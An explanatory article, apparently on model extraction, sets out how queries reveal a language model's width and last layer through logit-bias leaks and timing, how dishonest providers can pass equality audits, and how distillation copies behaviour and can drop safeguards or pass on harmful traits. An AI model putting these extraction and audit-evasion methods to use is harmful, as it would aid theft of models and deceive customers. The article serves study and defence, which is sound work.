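Rounding answers to four decimals can change the numerator of the curvature estimate by up to 0.0002. With a step h of 0.01, this can put the curvature off by as much as 2, but with a step of 0.3 the error is at most about 0.002. In a test on one GELU block, the larger step raised the score for recovering the directions of the weights from 0.33 to 0.92. A larger step also blurs the curve, which limits how much rounding the querier can overcome this way.

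Language models usually calculate with fewer digits as well. In the standard 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.001. A slope estimated from two outputs near 1, at inputs 0.01 apart, could be off by 0.1 from rounding alone. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of weight extraction through a chip's power use, gives this low precision as one reason the query attacks don't apply to its 16-bit image networks. The others are that those networks are larger and that their layers don't steadily narrow.

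Even without these obstacles, extracting a large language model would take too many queries. Carlini and colleagues used about 30 queries per parameter on their largest network in 2020. At that rate, extracting the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 12 trillion queries, or nearly 400 years at 1,000 queries per second. Nobody has shown that the rate would hold for such a model, and answers with more numbers in them could lower it. The final step of a language model is much easier to recover because it is a plain matrix multiplication, which a querier can study with the same kind of linear algebra used to recover the loan scorer's weights.

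## What queries reveal about a language model's size, last layer and identity

The last step of a language model turns a short list of internal numbers, the hidden vector, into a long list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. If h is the hidden vector and W is a matrix with one row per token, the logits are

z = W·h

The length of h is the model's width. LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits. Because of this constraint, a querier who sees enough logits can work out the width. Wider models usually have more parameters, and many companies keep their models' parameter counts secret.

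### A model with four tokens and a width of two

Suppose a model has only four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. These are its logits for three prompts:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (3, 4) | Prompt 2, h = (5, 0) | Prompt 3, h = (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| no | (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| maybe | (1, 1) | 7 | 5 | −1 |
| later | (2, −1) | 2 | 10 | 10 |

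The querier sees only the logits. The four logits vary in only two independent ways, because two hidden numbers determine them all. The third answer is 1.2 times the second minus the first, and every later answer will also be a combination of the first two, so all the answers lie on one plane. If the width were three, the third answer would normally lie outside that plane, and the fourth would be the first that the querier could build from earlier ones.

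For larger models, the querier can count the independent answers with singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the independent directions in a table of numbers and gives each a size, called its singular value. The three answers above have singular values of 16.3, 9.4 and 0, so the width is two. Real logits contain rounding errors, which turn the zeros into small positive numbers, so the querier looks for a sudden drop in the values.

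The answers also reveal W, up to multiplication by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix G. In the first two answers, "yes" has the logits (3, 5), "no" (4, 0), "maybe" (7, 5) and "later" (2, 10). These pairs are the rows of W·G. They differ from the rows of W, but "maybe" is still the sum of "yes" and "no", and "later" is still twice "yes" minus "no". More queries won't reveal G, because a model with W·G as its last layer and earlier layers that produce G⁻¹·h would return the same logits for every prompt.

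### Measuring real models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues used this method on real models. They sent a model more random prompts than its width, stacked the logits into a matrix, and found the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. They tested it first on open models, where they could check the results:

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Typical error in W |
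|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The errors in W are those that remain after choosing the best possible G. A randomly initialised model would have been off by about 2 × 10⁻². GPT-2 Small is the only model whose estimated hidden dimension is clearly wrong, because its hidden vectors use only 757 of their 768 dimensions and the logits can't reveal the rest.

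The recovered width can also hint at which normalization a model uses. Just before W, some models apply LayerNorm, which subtracts the hidden vector's average from each entry. The entries then always sum to zero, so the recovered width is one less than the true width. RMSNorm, an alternative, skips the subtraction. A recovered width of 2,047 therefore suggests that the true width is 2,048 and that the model uses LayerNorm.

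W is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 7B it has about 131 million entries, or roughly 2% of the parameters.

### How a bias setting exposed the logits

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all of a model's logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers use such biases to steer a model towards certain words or restrict it to a fixed list of answers.

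The setting can expose a hidden logit, as in this example with the four-token model. Suppose a service returns only the top two log-probabilities. For prompt 1, the top token is "maybe", with a logit of 7, and the querier wants the logit of "later", which is too unlikely to appear. Adding 10 to that logit makes "later" the top token. The service now returns −0.007 for "later" and −5.007 for "maybe", a difference of 5. Subtracting the bias of 10 leaves −5, the true difference between the logits, 2 − 7. The querier can compare every other token with "maybe" in the same way.

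With five log-probabilities per answer, each query reveals four new logits and one reference. To find the width, the querier needs logits for only slightly more tokens than the width. Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
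| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 figures. The researchers recovered W only for ada and babbage, then deleted the data.

Carlini and colleagues write in a blog post that they had the idea for the attack in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They warned the affected providers that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered a bias setting, so the attack had never worked on its API.

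Restricting the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities means the attack needs more queries, but it remains possible. With both features, the best method used 0.25 queries per logit. With a bias and no log-probabilities, the best method used 3.7, about 15 times as many, and recovered the logits to 18 bits of precision instead of 23. Even a service that returned one log-probability and allowed only a bias of −1 would leak other tokens' probabilities. If a token has probability 0.1, lowering its logit by 1 raises the top token's probability from 0.5 to about 0.534, and the size of the rise reveals the 0.1. Removing the bias setting stops every version of the attack in the paper.

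A provider could also mislead the querier about the model's width. Carlini and colleagues show that adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise can make GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 wide instead of 768, with little effect on its predictions. Adding noise to the logits instead protects W much better than it protects the width. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested this on a toy model with a width of 64. The error in the recovered W grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still found the right width when the noise was as large as the logits.

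### Why the attack stops at the last layer

Carlini and colleagues doubt that their method can extend to the whole model, because it depends on the last layer being linear, and the earlier layers are nonlinear.

Khilar looks at what the logits reveal about those layers. LayerNorm and RMSNorm give every hidden vector the same length, so the hidden vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. In the four-token model, every h has length 5, and the logits for "maybe" (m) and "later" (l) always satisfy

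5m² − 2ml + 2l² = 225

which describes an ellipse. Fitting this shape reduces the unknown G to a rotation, as Carlini and colleagues had already shown, and the querier then knows the hidden vectors up to the same rotation.

That still leaves most of a lower layer undetermined in Khilar's example. The inputs to the toy model varied in only 8 of its 64 dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output. That fraction, 87.5%, follows directly from choosing 8 dimensions out of 64, so it is weak evidence of how much of a commercial model can't be recovered. But in any model, if no prompt produces activity in some direction, no answer can reveal the weights that act on it. The toy model's logits also spanned only 40 dimensions, so the standard attack would have reported a width of 40.

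### Size from one log-probability and a clock

Ellis and colleagues designed their attack, NightVision, for services that have removed the bias setting and return a log-probability only for the token the model produced. The querier can't choose that token, but finding the singular values requires a complete table, with the same tokens measured under every prompt. If "later" never comes up under prompt 2, the table is missing that entry.

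To fill the table, NightVision starts with 20,000 prompts and sends each one up to a million times at temperature 2. Each prompt is five random characters from a mixture of scripts, emoji and symbols. For one of these prompts, the 100 most likely tokens had 14% of the probability at temperature 2, compared with 34% for a more predictable prompt. The method then discards the prompts and tokens with the most gaps until the remaining table is complete.

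The resulting values fall gradually, without the sudden drop that Carlini and colleagues saw. NightVision finds the sharpest bend in the curve and rounds up to a multiple of 128, because developers nearly always choose such widths. On 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method searched for the bend between 1,655 and 3,077, below the true width of 4,096, because even a million samples per prompt had not filled in enough of the table.

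The second part of the attack uses response times. For long prompts, most of the work lies in comparing every token with every other, so the time grows roughly as

T ≈ β·L·ℓ²·d + α

where ℓ is the length of the prompt in tokens, d is the width, L is the depth (the number of layers), and α and β depend on the hardware and software. The querier estimates α and β by timing open models, then times the target at several prompt lengths. This gives the product L·d, and dividing by the estimated width gives the depth.

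The total number of parameters P follows from typical proportions for a model of this kind:

P ≈ 2·V·d + 13·L·d²

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096, a depth of 32 and a vocabulary of 128,256, for which the formula gives 8.03 billion, the correct figure. An error in the width partly cancels out. If the querier's width is 20% too low and the timing is perfect, the depth comes out 25% too high and the total about 20% too low.

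Given an accurate width, NightVision estimated depth and total parameters to within about 53% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. When it used its own width estimates, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for total parameters. With a 65% error, a model with 8 billion parameters could be estimated at about 3 billion or 13 billion. For models under 3 billion, errors in depth and total parameters often exceeded 100%.

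The timing needs only about 10 million tokens, but finding the width of a model with billions of parameters takes more than 200 billion. Prices vary widely between models, but at $1 per million tokens, 200 billion tokens would cost $200,000, and the largest budget in the experiments, about 800 billion, would cost $800,000. That budget corresponds to 20 billion requests, which would take 231 days at 1,000 per second. A rival company could afford this, but it would get only a rough estimate, and the provider would have months to notice the huge volume of five-character nonsense. When the bias setting was available, queries costing $200 and $800 revealed the exact widths of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models.

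Ellis and colleagues also ran every target on their own hardware, whereas a commercial service adds delays from other customers' requests and may split one model across several chips. Moving between two types of graphics chip left the average error in depth and total size at about 50%, but the Qwen 3.5 models needed a different β because some of their layers don't compare every pair of tokens. Someone querying a model of unknown design wouldn't know which β to use. The width estimate doesn't work on reasoning models that return no log-probabilities.

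### Size from obscure facts

A much cheaper approach is to ask a model for facts it could only have memorised. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. Many ask when a museum, bridge or university was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

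The reasoning is that each stored fact takes up space in the parameters. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and earlier experiments suggest that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, about 6,000 parameters could store the answers to all 1,311 questions, which is too low a bound on the model's size to be useful. But the questions are only a sample, and a model that answers many of them correctly has probably memorised a vast number of other equally obscure facts.

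Li therefore calibrated the test on 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% of estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. For mixture-of-experts models, accuracy followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number used for each token.

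Newer open models did not score noticeably higher than older ones of the same size. Scores on reasoning tests, by contrast, have risen quickly at every size, so a size estimate calibrated on them would soon be out of date.

Among closed models, Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and that Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The companies don't disclose the true figures, and only two of the calibration models have more than a trillion parameters, so these ranges are probably too narrow.

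The estimates are also very sensitive to anything else that changes the score. By Li's calibration, a 5-point drop halves the estimated size. Claude Opus 4.5 is estimated at 892 billion parameters and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the lower estimate to more frequent refusals, since "I don't know" is scored as a wrong answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it wrote out its reasoning first, which would make its estimated size about 12 times as large. Training also affects the estimates. Li's method put Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

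The 1,311 short answers to these questions are enough to tell a small model from a very large one, but not to tell whether a company's new model is twice the size of its old one.

### Testing whether a service runs the advertised model

Li also judges how closely two models are related by how often they give the same wrong answers. If both misdate an obscure museum to the same year, for example, one may be derived from the other. Successive versions of GPT-5 shared fewer than 10% of their wrong answers on rare facts, which Li takes as a sign that OpenAI retrained the model each time rather than just adjusting the same weights.

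A customer usually wants to know only whether a company is running the model it advertises. Many companies sell access to the same open models, and they can save money by running a smaller model or a quantised one, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the customer's question as a two-sample test. The customer collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

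Suppose the genuine model answers a question with "approve" 60% of the time and "refuse" 40%, while a substitute says "approve" 90% of the time. Two genuine answers match with probability 0.52, two substitute answers with probability 0.82, and one of each with probability 0.58. The test measures the distance between the models as

0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18

If the service ran the genuine model, all three probabilities would be equal and the distance would be zero. For longer answers, the test counts the positions where two answers have the same token. This can miss some differences. A service that answered "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half would look the same as one that answered "yes no" half the time and "no yes" the other half.

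Two samples from the same model differ a little by chance, so the customer can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, measure the distance again, and repeat this many times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the customer rejects the service's claim. An honest service then has about a 5% chance of failing the test.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on quantised models and on models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets the provider recognise its own text. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test's median detection rate for these changes was 77.4%. It detected swaps for an unrelated model every time, and swaps between members of the Llama family about 75% of the time.

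They then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. The threshold was strict enough that chance would explain less than one failure. Each audit cost under $1. All of Perplexity's services failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Amazon had several failures, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai had none. (Liang co-founded Together.ai, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.)

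A failed test doesn't prove that a company cheated, because a watermark, a mistake in the sampling code or a cache of stored answers could also change the distribution. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations of this kind. For closed models such as GPT or Claude, customers have no trusted copy to compare with. They can still compare this month's answers with last month's, which would reveal an unannounced update but not whether the original model was the advertised one.

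### How a dishonest provider can pass

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the provider tries to avoid detection. The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Models often gave the right family name, but their answers about size or quantisation were right less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a system prompt instructing the model to give another name, and this usually worked when tested.

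Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise a model's writing style. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers that told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and distinguished larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80% accuracy. Cai and colleagues later trained classifiers to tell four models from their quantised versions, but accuracy stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing.

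The test by Gao and colleagues also did worse here, detecting quantisation less than 20% of the time on the smaller models that Cai and colleagues tried. Its results therefore vary widely around the median of 77.4%, and a customer should find out how well the test works on the particular model before trusting a pass.

A provider can make any such test harder by using the substitute for only some requests. In the example above, if the provider sends 20% of requests to the substitute, the service returns "approve" 66% of the time. The distance is proportional to the square of the substitute's share, so it falls from 0.18 to 0.0072, which is 4% of the original. The customer would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

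The provider could also recognise an audit, for example from a well-known benchmark question or the same prompt arriving ten times, and send only those requests to the genuine model. Customers can make this harder by testing with their own ordinary prompts. A method by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025), also avoids repetition by asking the service for only one answer per prompt. It then generates about 100 answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among them by the probability the copy gives each one. If both run the same model, the service's answers should be spread evenly across the ranking over many prompts.

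If the service returns log-probabilities, the customer can check the model more directly. They can run the trusted copy on the same text and compare the numbers token by token, instead of estimating them from frequencies. Rounding causes small differences even when the provider runs the promised model, so the customer has to know how large those differences usually are. Cai and colleagues found that this analysis gives stronger guarantees than text alone. A provider can prevent it by withholding the log-probabilities, and four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 (Amazon Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic) returned none.

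### The last layer as a signature

The geometry of the logits can also identify a model. In the four-token model, the logit of "maybe" is always the sum of the logits of "yes" and "no". Another model would almost certainly break this rule, so anyone who knows the plane can check whether a set of logits could have come from the four-token model. The check identifies only the last layer, because the logits would stay on the same plane if a developer retrained the earlier layers and left W unchanged.

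The ellipse is a stricter signature than the plane and much harder to copy from queries. Learning the plane for a model with a width of 4,096 takes about 4,096 independent sets of logits. An ellipsoid in that many dimensions has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, unknown coefficients, and each set of logits supplies only one equation. A forger with only query access would therefore need about 2,000 times as many sets of logits to produce convincing fakes.

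This check could help show that a set of logits came from a particular closed model whose weights nobody else has. It is much less useful against a company that sells access to an open model, because the company has the genuine W and could run a cheaper model, move the resulting logits onto the right plane and rescale them to fit the ellipsoid. The check also requires logits for more tokens than the model's width, and ordinary services no longer expose that many.

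Stronger proof of a model's identity needs the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues suggest that the provider run the model in secure hardware that can certify which model produced an answer. The provider could instead attach a cryptographic proof to each answer. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier.

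## Copying a model's behaviour by training on its outputs

A querier can copy what a model does without recovering its weights. They send it inputs, save the answers and train another model to give the same answers, which is called distillation. The queried model is the teacher and the copy is the student. The student can have a different architecture, so a partner of the bank could train a decision tree on the loan scorer's answers. Security researchers call the copy a surrogate when it stands in for the original, for instance when an attacker uses it to plan attacks on the original offline.

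Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Some companies, including OpenAI, also offer distillation tools to business customers, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes this authorised use from "adversarial distillation", which can copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. The training works the same way in both cases.

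### What the student learns from each answer

Suppose the bank returns both probabilities for the applicant (1, 1), which are 0.378 for "approve" and 0.622 for "refuse". The student gives its own probabilities q, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss

L = −Σ pₖ·ln(qₖ)

where pₖ is the teacher's probability for answer k. A student that gives each answer 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.663, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training adds up this loss over every input in the transcript.

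If the bank returns only "refuse", the querier has to treat the teacher's probability of refusal as 1. The loss becomes −ln(q_refuse), which keeps falling as the student's probability of refusal rises towards 1, even though (1, 1) was a fairly close case. Only the labels of similar applicants can correct this overconfidence.

For sampled text, the querier trains the student to predict each token y_t of the teacher's answer from the prompt x and the tokens before it:

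L = −Σ ln q(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

If the teacher answers "approve" in 38% of samples and "refuse" in 62%, this loss averages to the same value as the loss for full probabilities. Sampled text therefore trains the student towards the same target, but it takes more samples because each one is noisy.

Probabilities are more useful when there are many classes. If a teacher gives a photo 0.90 for "dog", 0.09 for "wolf" and 0.01 for "cat", the querier also learns that this dog looks rather like a wolf. The querier can emphasise the smaller numbers by applying a temperature, as in sampling. At temperature 2, the three probabilities become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

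Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, measured how much a teacher's answers improved a student. The teacher was a large image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photos, and the students were trained on about 130,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. A student trained with ImageNet's own labels had the right class among its top five guesses for 83.5% of test pictures. The figure was 84.8% with the teacher's probabilities for all 1,000 classes and 85.0% with only the teacher's five highest. Hiding the other 995 probabilities therefore gave the owner no protection. The teacher's answers added little to what the student could learn from ordinary labels, though a querier without any labels would have needed them.

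### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be good in two ways. Accuracy is how often it gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original. Suppose the bank's model is wrong about applicants 3 and 7 out of ten:

| Copy | Wrong about | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 7 | 80% | 100% |
| B | Nobody | 100% | 80% |
| C | 1 and 2 | 80% | 60% |

A rival lender would want copy B, but someone studying which applicants the bank wrongly refuses would want copy A. Copy C would mislead that person, even though it is as accurate as the bank.

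Ordinary distillation is much better at producing accuracy than fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same clothing pictures and teacher's answers, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies agreed with each other on 93.4% of test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to cause mistakes, and 60.2% of random-noise images. Each copy was right on about 90% of test pictures, so any two had to agree on at least about 80%. Fixing the starting weights and the order raised agreement on test pictures only to 93.7%, because rounding differences in the graphics chip still made the training runs diverge.

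The two goals therefore need different queries. Typical inputs are enough for accuracy, since the student will be given similar ones later. However, training on them leaves the student's answers to unusual inputs largely to chance, and adding more typical inputs doesn't help much. A querier who wants agreement on every input has to look for kinks, as in exact weight recovery, and these may occur at inputs that look nothing like photographs.

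### Choosing what to ask

A querier with plenty of realistic inputs can keep the number of queries low by sending only some of them to the teacher. Jagielski and colleagues used a method called MixMatch, which also trains the student on its own guesses for the inputs it hasn't sent. The table gives the students' accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number pictures, and on CIFAR-10:

| Data | Queried inputs only, 250 | Queried inputs only, 4,000 | MixMatch, 250 | MixMatch, 4,000 | Teacher |
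|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.3% | 94.3% | 95.8% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.4% | 86.5% | 88.0% | 93.3% | 95.8% |

On both datasets, MixMatch did better with 250 queries than the ordinary method did with 4,000. But the querier had tens of thousands of suitable pictures, the same ones the teacher had learned from, so an outsider would probably do worse.

A querier without such data can use public pictures of other things. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz trained usable copies of image classifiers this way in *Knockoff Nets* (2018), including a copy of a commercial service for about $30. A querier can also generate artificial inputs, but this takes far more queries. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021), Truong, Maini and colleagues needed 20 million queries to reach 92% of the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifier they were copying.

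Active selection uses the current copy to choose the next query. Tramèr and colleagues did this by querying points near their copy's decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues built surrogates with another method, which starts with a few realistic inputs and changes each one in the direction that most affects the copy's answer. The answers to the new queries show where the copy's boundary is wrong.

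When the teacher is a language model, it can write the questions as well as the answers. For Alpaca, a 2023 chatbot, Stanford researchers started from 175 human-written tasks and had an OpenAI model produce 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500. CNAS points out that developers can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many of each.

### From imitating style to learning from reasoning

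*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the early impression that cheap chatbots like Alpaca were remarkably close to ChatGPT. Its models had up to 13 billion parameters and were trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But in tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models improved little or not at all on tasks that the training answers didn't cover well.

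The students had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and raters who didn't check the facts couldn't see the difference. Training on answers to one type of factual question did improve performance on that type. Using a better base model helped more than collecting more answers.

Reasoning models gave students more to learn from, because their transcripts include the steps that lead to an answer. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them written-out reasoning. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The same base model solved only 47.0% when it was trained without a teacher, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct attempts.

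Even a small transcript can help train a student model. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's models. Its score on the same competition rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, partly because the researchers also made it produce longer reasoning before answering. Since 1,000 examples are too few to teach a subject, the base model had probably learned much of the mathematics already, so these results don't contradict the 2023 finding about weaker base models. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that findings still conflict on how distillation compares with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear what makes the traces useful.

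### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that the querier never asked about and can't find in the transcript. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Similarly, students trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

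The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A model with two parameters, u and v, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose u determines the model's preference for owls, u + v determines which numbers it writes, and the teacher and student both start with u and v at zero. The developer gives the teacher a preference for owls by raising u to 1, which also changes its number output to 1. The student trains only on those numbers. Because u and v affect the numbers equally, training raises both by the same amount, to 0.5 each. The student's number output now matches the teacher's, and it has acquired half of the teacher's preference for owls.

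In another model, the numbers might depend on v − u. Learning to output 1 would then lower u to −0.5, weakening the student's preference for owls. Large networks with different starting weights link their outputs differently, so training one to match another's numbers has no consistent effect on its preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues prove that if the student and teacher have the same starting point, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student further from the teacher.

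Companies that distil a rival's closed model usually start from their own weights, so this effect should be weak for them. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (2026), Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla trained American base models on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher was 45 points more censored on questions sensitive in China than on matched questions, but the students were no more censored than the base models were before this training. The result comes from a company promoting its own distilled model, and there was little to censor in the financial answers. A student trained on its own answers did as well as one taught by the stronger Chinese model, so improvement after distillation doesn't prove that the ability came from the teacher.

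Safeguards can be lost for a similar reason. If the transcript contains only useful answers, the student has no refusals to imitate.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Besides collecting answers, DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade responses so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

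Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account information and, for MiniMax, the timing of the company's public product plans. It reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic describes this evidence in the post but doesn't include the records, and it uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

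OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attempts early in the year. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) called Anthropic's report the most detailed of the three and said the conduct breached the companies' terms of service. In a disclosure to a House committee, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs from US models for distillation.

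In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made a much broader accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they took billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, and that distillation forms the core of their development strategy. It lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models. Later versions of V3 could have used GPT-5's outputs, but the original R1 could not, because it came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August.

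OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts to obtain hidden reasoning. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI recorded 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and linked over 15,000 users to related activity. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one operation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

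OpenAI also didn't say how many requests succeeded. If all 16,000 did, the operators got 16 times as many reasoning traces as *s1* used, which could matter for copying a narrow skill.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was made by distillation. In October, The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* cited unnamed sources who claimed that newer DeepSeek and Moonshot models relied heavily on Astra's outputs. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. In talks with the US in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI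 Innovation* (2026) also calls the technique widely accepted.

American companies also distil other companies' models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a researcher at the US institute Ai2, describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and reports that Elon Musk's xAI distilled OpenAI's models.

Training a model on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is common in China. For *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that companies used American models' outputs in mainstream industrial work. Reuters also concluded that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

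How much the accused companies gained is much less certain. Counts of exchanges don't show which ones went into training or how well the models would have done without them. When Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Bloomberg it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Measuring the gain would require training the same student with and without the teacher's data, which outsiders can't do with a finished commercial model.

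### What hidden reasoning adds

In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, OpenAI describes an experiment of this kind on its own models. It trained copies of one pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. Some copies learned from what customers normally see (final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's tool use). Others learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. Because the copies started out identical, differences between them should reflect the type of data.

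After this first stage, the students trained on exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then gave both groups some reinforcement learning. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the students trained on exact reasoning stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computation tested, and the other students did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions only that the advantage persisted at higher computation budgets.

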